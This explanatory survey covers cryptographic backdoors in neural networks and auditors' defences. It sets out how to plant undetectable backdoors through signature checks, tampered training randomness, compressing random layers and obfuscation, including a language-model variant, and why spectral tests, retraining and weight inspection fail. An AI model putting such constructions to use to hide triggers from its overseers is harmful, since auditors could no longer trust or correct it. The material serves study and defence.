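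Each test involves only a few bits, so AND, OR and NOT gates are enough, and the verification circuit is in AC0. A signature check almost always outputs 0, and its security rests on how hard it is to find an input that makes it output 1. It doesn't need to look random, so the two-query attack on PRFs in AC0 doesn't matter here. But a signature becomes as long as the whole computation. If verification takes a million gates, Activate has to hide a million bits in the input.

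Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a four-layer network that checks a lattice-based signature directly. The scheme comes from *Bonsai Trees, or How to Delegate a Lattice Basis* (Cash, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2011). A message m and its signature σ are both lists of bits, and the signature is valid if

m · Aᵢ · σ = yᵢ (mod q) for every i from 1 to n.

The matrices Aᵢ and numbers yᵢ are part of the public key. If the entries of σ could be any numbers modulo q, anyone could solve these equations by elimination. Requiring the entries to be bits makes the equations hard to solve. The signing key contains extra information about the matrices that makes solving them easy. Without that key, an efficient forger can't even find bits that bring every left-hand side to within αq of its target modulo q, for a certain constant α below 1/2. The network can therefore tolerate errors of this size.

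Each left-hand side is a weighted sum of products of one message bit and one signature bit. The network computes it in four layers:

1. Threshold gates multiply every message bit by every signature bit. The product of two bits is their AND.
2. For each equation, a unit computes the weighted sum of the products, subtracts the target to get a number z, and outputs sin(πz/q). This is 0 when z is a multiple of q, and its absolute value is largest halfway between multiples.
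3. Threshold gates test whether each sine is close enough to 0. This takes two gates per equation, one for the upper limit and one for the lower.
4. An AND gate accepts if all the tests succeed.

Adding this backdoor to a network of depth d gives a network of depth max(d, 4), as Goldwasser and colleagues count depth.

### A toy check with modulus 8

Suppose the message (m₁, m₂) and the signature (σ₁, σ₂) each have two bits. The first layer outputs m₁σ₁, m₁σ₂, m₂σ₁ and m₂σ₂. The weights for the three equations are (2, 1, 0, 4), (0, 5, −1, −1) and (2, 0, 0, 3), and the targets are 1, 5 and 0. The modulus is 8, and the check allows an error of 1 in each equation.

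For the message (1, 0), the products are σ₁, σ₂, 0 and 0, so the three sums are 2σ₁ + σ₂, 5σ₂ and 2σ₁.

| Signature | Sums | Distances from the targets, modulo 8 | Absolute values of the sines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.38, 0.92, 0 | Reject |
| (0, 1) | 1, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Accept |
| (1, 0) | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.38, 0.92, 0.71 | Reject |
| (1, 1) | 3, 5, 2 | 2, 0, 2 | 0.71, 0, 0.71 | Reject |

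A distance of 1 gives a sine of 0.38 and a distance of 2 gives 0.71, so the third layer can use a limit of 0.5. Only the signature (0, 1) passes. The other three messages have no valid signature in this example, but a real scheme uses signatures long enough for every message to have one. The table lists every possible signature, but real signatures are far too long for a forger to try them all.

### Replacing the sine with threshold gates

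Threshold gates can replace the sine units, which are unusual in neural networks and do not belong in a threshold circuit. Each weighted sum is a whole number in a limited range, and the check accepts sums that fall into one of several bands spaced q apart. For a band from a to b, one gate tests whether the sum is at least a and another whether it is at least b + 1. The first output minus the second is 1 inside the band and 0 outside it.

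Adding these differences for all the bands of one equation gives 1 if the equation holds within the allowed error and 0 otherwise. The final gate can add the results for all the equations and test whether the total reaches n. Kane and Williams use the same technique to merge sums that take only two values into the next gate.

In the toy check, the second sum lies between −2 and 5. The accepted values in this range are 4 and 5, which are close to the target, and −2, which equals 6 modulo 8. One gate tests whether the sum is at least −1, and another tests whether it is at least 4. Subtracting the first output from 1 and adding the second gives 1 for the accepted values and 0 for the others. The first and third equations need only one gate each, to test whether their sums are at least 3 and at least 2, respectively. Including the four product gates and the output gate, the check uses nine gates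 in three layers, one layer fewer than the version with sines.

The circuit also stays small for real signatures. With k message bits, ℓ signature bits and weights between 0 and q − 1, a sum has at most kℓ + 1 bands, however large q is, so the n equations need at most about 2nkℓ comparison gates.

A ReLU version needs an extra safeguard if the inputs can take values between 0 and 1. Finding bits that satisfy the equations is hard, but linear programming can find suitable fractions in polynomial time. Someone with the weights could then open the backdoor without a signature. The designer can prevent this with Daniely and Vardi's method of forcing the output to 0 on in-between inputs. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) studies this mismatch between cryptography designed for bits and networks that compute with real numbers.

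### What the bank's auditor can do

The signature backdoor affects the auditor's three tasks differently. The table assumes that one-way functions exist and that the auditor is efficient.

| Task | With query access | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the model | Impossible | Possible if the auditor recognises the signature check |
| Find a trigger | Impossible | Impossible |
| Flag a given input | Not ruled out | Easy if the auditor recognises the signature check |

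An auditor who recognises the signature check can run it on any incoming application, because verification needs only the public key. The auditor could also remove the check from the network. With query access, the auditor can look for signs that an application is fragile, since changing almost any bit of a signed application invalidates its signature and usually returns the output to what h would give. A later section discusses defences based on this fragility.

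An auditor who finds the signature check and fully understands it can prove that the classifier contains a backdoor, but can't demonstrate the backdoor in use because they can't produce an input that passes the check. They may still find ordinary adversarial examples of h, since the theorem covers only inputs on which h and h̃ differ.

How easy the check is to recognise depends on how the attacker builds it. Kim says in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that it might be a separate piece of Python code attached to the network. Van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, built a check like this with RSA signatures and says anyone with the full model could easily detect it. He also built a version that uses a hash function disguised as a model and a different signature scheme, which verifies signatures mainly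 through matrix operations. He considers this version hard to spot but has no proof that it is hidden.

Goldwasser and colleagues don't have such a proof either. They say their lattice-based network looks more like a naturally trained one, but that they could not formalise this. Obfuscating h̃ doesn't immediately solve the problem, because iO's guarantee covers only equivalent circuits, and h and h̃ give different outputs on signed inputs.

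Finding a signature check also doesn't prove bad intent. Ngo and colleagues use the same design to watermark models, authenticate users and trace leaked copies.

### Why further training may not remove it

The bank could try to disable a backdoor it can't find by training the classifier a little more on its own data. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the loss, which measures the network's errors. On ordinary data, the signature check always fails. If the check's last unit is a ReLU or a threshold gate, that unit stays at 0, and small changes to the weights inside the check don't affect the output. The gradients for those weights are therefore zero, so training leaves them unchanged while it adjusts the rest of the classifier.

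Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any network N of depth d has an equivalent network N′ of depth d + 1 that gradient descent doesn't change, whatever the loss function. N′ is only a constant factor larger than N and takes linear time to construct.

N′ consists of three copies of N that receive the same input, and a gate that outputs their majority. If N has a million gates and ten layers, N′ has three million and one gates and eleven layers. Changing one weight in one copy can affect only that copy's output, and the other two still determine the majority. The majority gate has weights of 1 and a threshold of 3/2. When the copies agree, changing its threshold to any value between 0 and 3, or one of its weights to any value above −1/2, doesn't affect the output. No small change to a single weight affects the output on any input, so every gradient is zero.

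The theorem applies to less of real training than "any loss function" suggests. The proof assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, depends on the weights directly, so it would still change them. The proof also relies on each copy outputting exactly 0 or 1. People usually train classifiers with a smooth output in place of the step, and the gradients are then generally not zero. The theorem also does not cover methods that make large changes to many weights at once, such as adding noise to all of them or deleting neurons.

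A network that gradient descent can't change would also be suspicious, because a bank that trained it on new data would find every weight unchanged. The signature check alone is a better choice for an attacker, since the rest of the classifier still learns normally.

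## Backdoors hidden in the randomness of training

An auditor who reads the weights may recognise a signature check, because honest training would not have produced one. Goldwasser and colleagues also found backdoors that add nothing to the network. To plant one, the attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers.

### Undetectability under weight access

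A backdoor is undetectable under weight access if an efficient observer who sees every weight and connection has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing the networks that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. This must hold for any data.

An attacker can meet this requirement only if Train makes random choices, because the backdoor has to be hidden in those choices. If Train makes none, an auditor with the training data can rerun it, compare the two networks weight by weight, and detect even the smallest change.

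Goldwasser and colleagues therefore chose a method that leaves a great deal to chance. Rahimi and Recht introduced learning over random features in 2007. It trains a network with one hidden layer in two steps:

1. Draw the first-layer weights at random and never change them. Each hidden unit turns the input into one number, called a feature.
2. Train the output layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features and outputs its sign.

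The attacker changes only the first step, drawing the weights from a different distribution with a secret key built in. Suppose an efficient auditor could tell the resulting networks from honest ones. Then anyone could tell the two weight distributions apart by taking a sample of weights, training an output layer on top and giving the auditor the finished network. Training the output layer is efficient, so this test would be efficient too. Therefore, if no efficient test can tell the distributions apart, no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor.

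The argument holds for any efficient way of training the output layer, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples. It still holds even if the auditor has the training data, or a proof that the company ran the algorithm correctly, as long as the company chose the random numbers.

### Random Fourier features and continuous LWE

In a network with random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g · x + b)). Here x is the input, g is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and b is a random number between 0 and 1.

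The backdoor key is a vector ω. The attacker draws every g so that g · ω is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds ω to the input. This shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the sign of every feature. The weighted sum therefore changes sign, and the classifier's output flips.

A toy example has the key ω = (1, 2) and two hidden units with g = (0.7, 0.4) and g = (−0.5, 0.5), both with b = 0. The products g · ω are 1.5 and 0.5. The output weights are 0.6 and −0.8.

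| Input | g · x | Features | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1 and 0 | 0.81 and 1 | −0.31 | −1 |
| (2, 3), after adding the key | 2.6 and 0.5 | −0.81 and −1 | 0.31 | 1 |

In the real construction, g · ω is only approximately a half-integer, so the new sum is not exactly the negative of the old one. The attacker makes the errors small enough that the output still flips, unless the original sum was almost zero.

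Nobody can efficiently tell these weights from honestly generated ones if a continuous version of LWE is hard. The problem is to tell real pairs (y, z) from random ones, where y is a Gaussian vector in both cases. In real pairs, z is the fractional part of ω · y plus a small error, where ω is a fixed secret vector. In random pairs, z is uniformly random between 0 and 1. Bruna, Regev and their co-authors proved in 2021 that if ω has d coordinates and a length of at least 2√d, anyone who can efficiently solve this problem can solve worst-case lattice problems on a quantum computer.

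To turn the pairs into first-layer weights, we keep only the vectors y for which z is close to 1/2. If the pairs are real, ω · y is then close to a half-integer, so the kept vectors are backdoored weights. If the pairs are random, z is independent of y, so the kept vectors are ordinary Gaussian weights. An auditor who could tell backdoored weights from honest ones could therefore solve continuous LWE.

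The attacker can build the key into d randomly chosen input coordinates and draw the weights for all the others honestly. With a million coordinates and d = 100, activating the backdoor changes 100 coordinates by a total length of 20. But the security then comes from a problem in dimension 100 instead of a million, so a smaller d makes the change to the input less conspicuous but the key easier to find.

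In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) ran standard statistical tests on small backdoored and honest networks and found no difference between them. They caution that networks this small provide no evidence of cryptographic hardness.

This backdoor is replicable, unlike the signature backdoor. Anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract them to get ω and use it on any other input. A more basic weakness, reported by Bogdanov and colleagues, is that an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples in this network than the key provides. The key therefore gives its holder no advantage over outsiders, even though it is well hidden.

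### Random ReLU features and planted cliques

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second example, in which each hidden unit computes ReLU(g · x) and the classifier outputs 1 if the average of these values exceeds a threshold. An honest trainer draws the weight vectors g with variance 1 in every direction. The attacker picks a secret vector ν of length 1 with only k nonzero entries and draws the weights with variance 1 + θ in the direction of ν.

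To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of ν to the input, which makes g · x vary more from one hidden unit to the next. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a wider spread gives a higher average. For a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU is about 0.4σ.

Suppose θ = 0.5 and the input has length 1 and is at right angles to ν. Before activation, g · x has variance 1 and the average feature is 0.4. Adding 4ν raises the variance to 1 + 16 × 1.5 = 25, so σ = 5 and the average is 2.0. The output becomes 1, but the backdoor can't force an output of −1.

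The key helps little in this example too. Adding any other vector of length 4 at right angles to the input raises the variance to 17 and the average to 1.6. Ordinary inputs of length 1 all give averages close to 0.4, so a useful threshold must be near 0.4, and anyone can exceed it by making the input longer.

Finding ν from the weights is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting extra variance along a direction with few nonzero entries. Its hardness follows from the planted clique assumption, which concerns a random graph that joins each pair of n vertices with probability 1/2. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has also picked k vertices and joined them all to each other, if k is much smaller than √n.

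The parameters must be chosen more carefully than in the sketch, because an auditor can also examine the coordinates one at a time. The extra variance is spread over k coordinates, so each gets about θ/k. With 10,000 hidden units, an auditor can measure the variance of each coordinate to within about 1.4%. If θ = 0.5 and k = 5, each secret coordinate has 10% too much variance, which is easy to detect. If k = 100, the excess is only 0.5%, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

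### Why spectral tests fail

Spectral tests look for directions in which a set of vectors varies more than it should. They are a common defence against backdoors that attackers plant by corrupting the training data.

In the Fourier construction, the weights lie on thin parallel layers perpendicular to ω, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If the key has length 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1. The layers are so closely spaced that the variance along ω differs from 1 by less than one part in 10³⁰⁰⁰, so a spectral test can't detect them. An auditor who knew ω could see the layers immediately by computing g · ω for each hidden unit. Someone with unlimited time could find ω by trying every direction, because the network has enough hidden units to identify the right one.

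The ReLU construction increases the variance along ν, but not by enough to stand out. If there are as many hidden units as input coordinates, the measured variance of honest weights ranges by chance from almost 0 to about 4, depending on the direction. A true variance of 1.5 is well within this range. The auditor would have to search only directions with few nonzero entries, which is the sparse PCA problem again.

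### How close these networks are to threshold circuits

Rounding turns both networks into threshold circuits of depth 2. If we round the inputs and first-layer weights to logarithmically many bits, g · x can take only polynomially many values v₁ < v₂ < …. Any function f of g · x, such as a cosine or a ReLU, is then a weighted sum of threshold gates. The sum starts at f(v₁), and for each later value vⱼ, a gate adds f(vⱼ) − f(vⱼ₋₁) if g · x ≥ vⱼ. The output unit compares a weighted sum of these gates with a threshold, so it is also a threshold gate.

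Rounding doesn't make the backdoor easier to detect, since an auditor could also round the weights. It doesn't disable the backdoor, because the keys tolerate errors of this size. A backdoor can therefore hide in circuits with too few layers for a strong PRF, which needs at least three layers of unweighted threshold gates.

### A backdoor that unlimited computation cannot detect

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor for deep networks that even an auditor with unlimited computing time can barely detect. The backdoor produces a different kind of adversarial example, in which a large change to the input leaves the output almost the same. Someone could use it to make a recognition system treat two very different images as a match.

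The theorem covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix A, which training doesn't change. It compresses n input numbers to m, where m is much smaller than n.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink distances by more than fixed factors. The ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest is called the distortion.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

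Random compression is a standard technique because it approximately preserves distances between data points. The constraint on the later layers is more restrictive, since it rules out ordinary ReLU, which sends all negative numbers to zero, and any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs. A classifier with ten categories would normally need such a layer, so Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network that outputs a long vector describing an image. They used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero.

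The key is a random vector z in which each entry is 1 or −1. The attacker draws each row of A as an ordinary Gaussian vector and then shifts it slightly along z, so that its product with z is almost zero. For example, with z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and the row (0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.8), the product is −0.2. Adding 0.05z gives (0.55, 1.15, −0.25, 0.85), whose product with z is 0. For rows with n = 10,000 entries, the typical shift is about 0.01 per entry.

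To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds z to the input. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the first layer's output hardly changes, and the later layers can't magnify the difference by much.

Honest matrices have vectors like z too. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ choices of z. For a random z, a given entry of Az is about 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller than usual with probability roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and all 100 entries are that small with probability roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. With a suitable constant factor in the bound on the entries' size, a typical honest matrix has many such vectors.

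The attacker's procedure produces each matrix with probability proportional to its number of such vectors. If every matrix had the same number, planted matrices would follow exactly the same distribution as honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little from matrix to matrix, so the two distributions are close.

### Distance and strength

The theorem measures this closeness by total variation distance, the largest advantage any observer can have in distinguishing honest from planted networks, even with unlimited computation. This distance is at most √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors.

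It also gives a lower bound on the strength of the backdoor. This is the smallest distance between the outputs for two different inputs that an efficient outsider can find, divided by the largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z. A strength above 1 means that the key holder can do something outsiders can't. Again up to logarithmic factors, the strength is at least

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion).

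For n = 10,000 and m = 100, ignoring logarithmic factors, the distance is about 0.1. The strength is about 2¹⁰⁰/1,000, or 10²⁷, before dividing by the distortion. Leaky ReLU usually multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, so each layer can contribute a factor of 100 to the distortion. Ten layers could reduce the guaranteed strength to about 10⁷.

Unlike the distance bound, the strength bound needs a hardness assumption. Changing one input coordinate by 1 changes each first-layer output by about 1. If worst-case lattice problems are hard, no efficient outsider can do much better than this in an honest network. Bogdanov and colleagues extend this to planted networks by showing that an outsider who succeeds on them with probability p would succeed on honest ones with probability at least about p². A success rate of one in a thousand on planted networks would mean a rate of at least about one in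 a million on honest ones, which would still be enough to break the assumption.

An advantage of 0.1 is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a simple test that adds up the squares of all the entries in A achieves part of it. For honest matrices of this size, the total averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Planted matrices have almost no length along z, which lowers the average by 100, so a test for low totals has an advantage of about 0.03. This is nearly useless on a single network, but if a company planted keys in 1,000 such networks, their combined total would be more than two standard deviations below the average for honest networks.

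The key also requires very precise weights. In the example, the entries of Az are around 10⁻²⁸, so the weights need more than 100 bits. Threshold circuits can still do the arithmetic in constant depth if the number of layers is fixed. But rounding the weights to the common 16-bit format would change the entries of Az to around 0.01, and the backdoor would lose most of its strength.

Bogdanov and colleagues' image network has n = 784 and m = 256, which is too little compression for the theorem. The formulas give a distance of about 0.6 and a strength below 1. In separate tests with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, they planted vectors z for which Az had a length of around 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three fast search algorithms found no vector that gave a length below 0.03. The planted vectors are far better than any that an honest matrix of this size is likely to have, so an auditor with unlimited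 time could detect them. Bogdanov and colleagues think it is plausible that no efficient auditor could.

### What there is for an auditor to find

In the range the theorem covers, it's unclear what an auditor should look for. In a network from the Fourier construction, adding a single vector to an input reverses all the features, which almost never happens in honest networks. An auditor misses this only for lack of computing time. Networks from Bogdanov and colleagues' construction have no such distinguishing property, because honest networks contain the same kind of colliding inputs, and the same weights could have come from honest training or from the backdoored procedure.

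The difference is that the maker of a planted network knows z. If an honest company somehow found such a vector after training, it would have the same power over its network as an attacker who had planted it. Whether a network has a backdoor therefore depends on what someone knows, which can't be determined from the weights.

An auditor could instead check whether the network has dangerous collisions, but practically every network with this design has them, whether or not someone planted a backdoor. A bank that is worried about collisions should therefore reject the design, whoever trained the network. The bank could also ask how the company chose its random numbers, but that means investigating the training process as well as the model.

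A company can also reveal z as strong evidence that it made the network, since nobody can efficiently find z from the weights. Anyone can check the claim by running the network on the all-zero vector and on z and comparing the outputs.

### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscation

The constructions so far require a random first layer that training does not change. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction by assuming that an honest company trains a network in any way it likes and then obfuscates it with iO before release, perhaps to protect its trade secrets or training data. If iO and one-way functions exist, an attacker can give any such network a backdoor that is non-replicable and undetectable even to someone with access to the weights.

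Since iO's guarantee covers only equivalent circuits, the attacker can't simply obfuscate a network with a signature check. A standard way around this uses a pseudorandom generator:

1. Start with the honest network, padded to the necessary size and obfuscated.
2. Add a signature check that works only if the input also contains a string that the generator maps to a stored value y. Choose y at random and make it much longer than the string. Almost certainly no string maps to y, so the check never works and the network is equivalent to the honest one. By the guarantee of iO, the obfuscated versions look alike.
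3. Replace y with the generator's output on a secret string. An observer who noticed the change could break the generator. The signature check now works for anyone who has both the secret string and the signing key.

An altered input reveals the secret string but not the signing key, so seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

The drawback is that even the honest networks contain obfuscated circuits, so a bank that expects an ordinary network could refuse them. iO is also far too inefficient for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They extend the attack to language models, where the attacker can't hide a message in the last digits of a number, so this version assumes a method for hiding messages in ordinary text.

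| Construction | Honest network | Who can't detect it | Assumption behind undetectability | Replicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosines | Efficient auditors | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | Yes |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU features | One hidden layer of random ReLUs | Efficient auditors | Planted clique | Yes |
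| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a random compressing first layer | All auditors, except for an advantage of about √(m/n) | None | Yes |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, after obfuscation | Efficient auditors | iO and one-way functions | No |

Bogdanov and colleagues also mention two groups that reported in 2026 hard-to-detect backdoors in more practical image classifiers, but with weaker guarantees than statistical undetectability.

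### More computation does not help

A predictor that has the weights can always run the network, so the limits on it concern only how much computation it needs. But under the relevant assumption, every polynomial-time test that an auditor could use to detect one of these backdoors fails, even one that uses a million times as much computation as the network.

This applies only to deciding whether a network is planted or honest. An auditor can still measure the network's accuracy, search for ordinary adversarial examples, reject a risky design or examine each input as it arrives.

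## What an auditor can still do

An efficient auditor may be unable to judge a model or find a trigger. The auditor could still flag a trigger when an attacker submits it, or make a backdoor useless without finding it.

### A game for flagging one input

Christiano and colleagues define their flagging game for a class of functions, such as all threshold circuits of a given size and depth. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. In the bank's terms, the game goes as follows:

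1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over applications and an honest classifier f from the class.
2. A referee draws an application x* from this distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored classifier f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of applications overall.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random application, or f* with x*.
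5. The defender, who has the classifier's full description and can draw more applications, accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f*, so guessing wins half the time.

The trigger x* has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could remove an existing backdoor instead of inserting a new one. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single n-bit password and 0 on everything else. An attacker who saw x* first could choose the f whose password is x* and an f* with another random password. Whether the defender received f with a random input or f* with x*, it would see a function with a random password and an unrelated random input, and could only guess. If the attacker has to choose f first, f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*, so f* must output 1 there. The password of f* must then be x*, and the defender can reject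 any input that is the password.

Under this rule, the game doesn't cover the signature backdoor, because the holder of a signing key constructs triggers, whereas the attacker in the game has to work with an application drawn at random.

### Defence with unlimited computation

Without limits on computing time, the outcome depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The password functions have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs. Threshold gates with two binary inputs have VC dimension 3, because they produce all eight patterns on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) but can't produce parity on all four pairs. If W bits are enough to store the weights of any network with a given design, the class of those networks has VC dimension at most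 W.

Christiano and colleagues proved that for a class of VC dimension d, the best defender fails with probability proportional to dε, until this reaches one half. This defender is therefore almost certain to succeed exactly when ε is far below 1/d.

An attacker who may change a fraction 1/d of the answers can take d inputs on which the class produces every pattern of answers, make those inputs equally likely, and choose f's answers on them at random. Flipping the answer on one of them, x*, gives a pattern that was just as likely, so the defender cannot detect the change.

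If ε is much smaller, the defender can relearn the function:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the given classifier.
2. Predict the answer on the suspicious input from these examples. An algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does this with an average error of at most d/m from m − 1 examples.
3. Repeat with fresh examples, and reject if most predictions disagree with the classifier's own answer.

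If the classifier is f*, each set of examples has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an input where f* and f disagree. The other sets contain only labels that agree with f, so most predictions match f. With d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each set has about 200,000 examples, and a defender who takes 2,000 votes wins at least 99.8% of the time.

A smaller ε restricts the attacker, so a backdoor that changes a single answer is the easiest kind to catch. However, the prediction algorithm takes exponential time.

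### Efficient defence and learning

A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence below 1 whenever ε is smaller than some inverse polynomial. Every class that can be learned efficiently from random examples under any distribution is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learner in place of the slow prediction algorithm. The defender doesn't need labelled data, since it can label examples by running the classifier.

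A defender can sometimes detect backdoors even in a class of functions that no efficient algorithm can learn, at least in a model where every program can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues describe such a class, with 2ⁿ functions that each read a different part of the shared function. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot replace one with another that differs only on rare inputs. In a second version, each function can have one exceptional input, which its description lists along with the output. The attacker can then always insert a backdoor, but the defender can detect it by checking whether the given input is the exceptional one.

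Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a PRF could replace the shared random function. The difficulty is that two PRF keys might give almost the same function. If the conjecture is true, someone who has the weights can easily defend some networks that outsiders can't predict.

Limits on learning also constrain attackers who can only poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels of examples. If training installs the rule, it has learned the rule from those labels, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with the same number of labelled triggers and non-triggers can repeat the training and recover the rule.

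Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rates rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input. Both did no better than chance when recovering the rule meant solving learning with rounding (LWR). The theorem doesn't cover attackers who write the weights or choose the random numbers used in training. Collecting enough triggers may also be difficult in practice.

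### How obfuscation defeats the defender

If iO and one-way functions exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a puncturable PRF, whose owner can alter the key so that it works on every input except one. The function's value on the missing input looks like a random bit to someone who has only this punctured key.

The tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali allows punctured keys, which give the function's value at every input except one. With three-bit inputs, the key punctured at 101 consists of the strings at nodes 0, 11 and 100. The string at 0 gives the values for the four inputs that start with 0, the string at 11 gives the values for 110 and 111, and the string at 100 gives the value for 100. None of them gives the value for 101. For 128-bit inputs, a punctured key contains 128 strings.

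The attacker uses an obfuscated PRF with a random key as f. After seeing x*, the attacker punctures the key at x*, stores the opposite of the correct answer for x*, and obfuscates the result to get f*.

To prove that the defender can't tell f from f*, we compare both with an intermediate program that has the punctured key and stores the correct answer for x*. The intermediate program computes the same function as f, so iO guarantees that their obfuscated versions look alike, even to someone who knows x*. The intermediate program differs from f* only in the stored bit. Someone with the punctured key can't tell the correct bit from a random one, so they can't tell it from its opposite either.

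An efficient defender can thus do only negligibly better than guessing, even though f* and f disagree on only one of 2ⁿ inputs. A defender with the original key could compute the correct answer for x* and immediately flag that input. Christiano and colleagues therefore call for research on defenders who know how a model was made.

### Does the attack work in constant depth?

It is an open question whether constant-depth threshold circuits are efficiently defendable. The theorem about polynomial-size circuits doesn't resolve it, because a smaller class gives the attacker fewer options. The attack would need f and f* to have constant depth, but both are obfuscated programs, and obfuscating a shallow circuit can produce a deep one.

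Signature checks avoid a similar problem by putting the value of every gate in the input. This doesn't work directly here because the attacker has to fix the input distribution before f* exists, so the inputs can't include its gate values.

Christiano and colleagues leave the question open even for circuits of logarithmic depth, which can compute everything in TC0. A defence for these circuits would also protect constant-depth threshold circuits, but an attack on logarithmic-depth circuits might need more than constant depth.

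If the PRFs in TC0 are secure, no defence can rely on an efficient learner for all of TC0. For AC0, however, the algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan gives a defence that runs in quasi-polynomial time if inputs are uniformly random and the backdoor changes a small enough share of answers.

### Defences that examine the computation

Christiano and colleagues also found a defence for decision trees that involves no learning. It follows the suspicious input through the tree and rejects it if the path is too long. This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. The defence assumes uniformly random inputs and trees of polynomial size.

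A fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs follow a given path that tests k bits. Suppose x* follows paths of length k in f and k* in f*. The two trees then disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least a fraction 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs. If ε = 2⁻⁵⁰, the two lengths must add up to at least 50, so at least one path has length 25 or more. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input follows a path that long with probability at most 1,000/2²⁵, or about 3 in 100,000. The long path is therefore almost certainly in f*, and a defender who rejects paths of length 25 or more is rarely wrong.

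For a circuit built from AND and OR gates, a defender might similarly look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample. With four inputs, it is

(((a OR (d AND b)) AND b) OR (d AND c)) AND c.

The formula "((a AND b) OR d) AND c" is equivalent to "(a AND b AND c) OR (d AND c)", so it differs from "d AND c" only when a, b and c are 1 and d is 0. The same pattern extends to n variables, where only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs is a trigger, but on random inputs every gate still receives each combination of values at least one eighth of the time. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender could rewrite such a formula before examining it.

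### Averaging over noisy copies

The bank can also try to neutralise backdoors without flagging anything. In randomised smoothing, it adds random noise to many copies of an application, runs the classifier on each copy and averages the results. The noise invalidates an ordinary signature in almost every copy, so the backdoor hardly affects the average.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this method for outputs between −1 and 1 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Changing the input by a distance r changes the averaged output by at most about 3.8r/σ, however the network was built. The drawback is a loss of accuracy. If the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are uniform over some region, the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d. The bank can also measure this loss on its own data.

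The guarantee is weak unless the input is enormous. Suppose d is 100 million, L is one in a million, and the bank allows the error to rise from 0.1 to 0.3. The bank can then use σ = 10, which ensures that any change shorter than 0.65 has an effect of at most a quarter of a point. This bound doesn't cover even flipping a single bit from 0 to 1, which is a change of length 1.

The number of evaluations doesn't depend on input size, but it can be large. By a standard bound, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99.9% probability takes about 1,500 evaluations, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 150,000.

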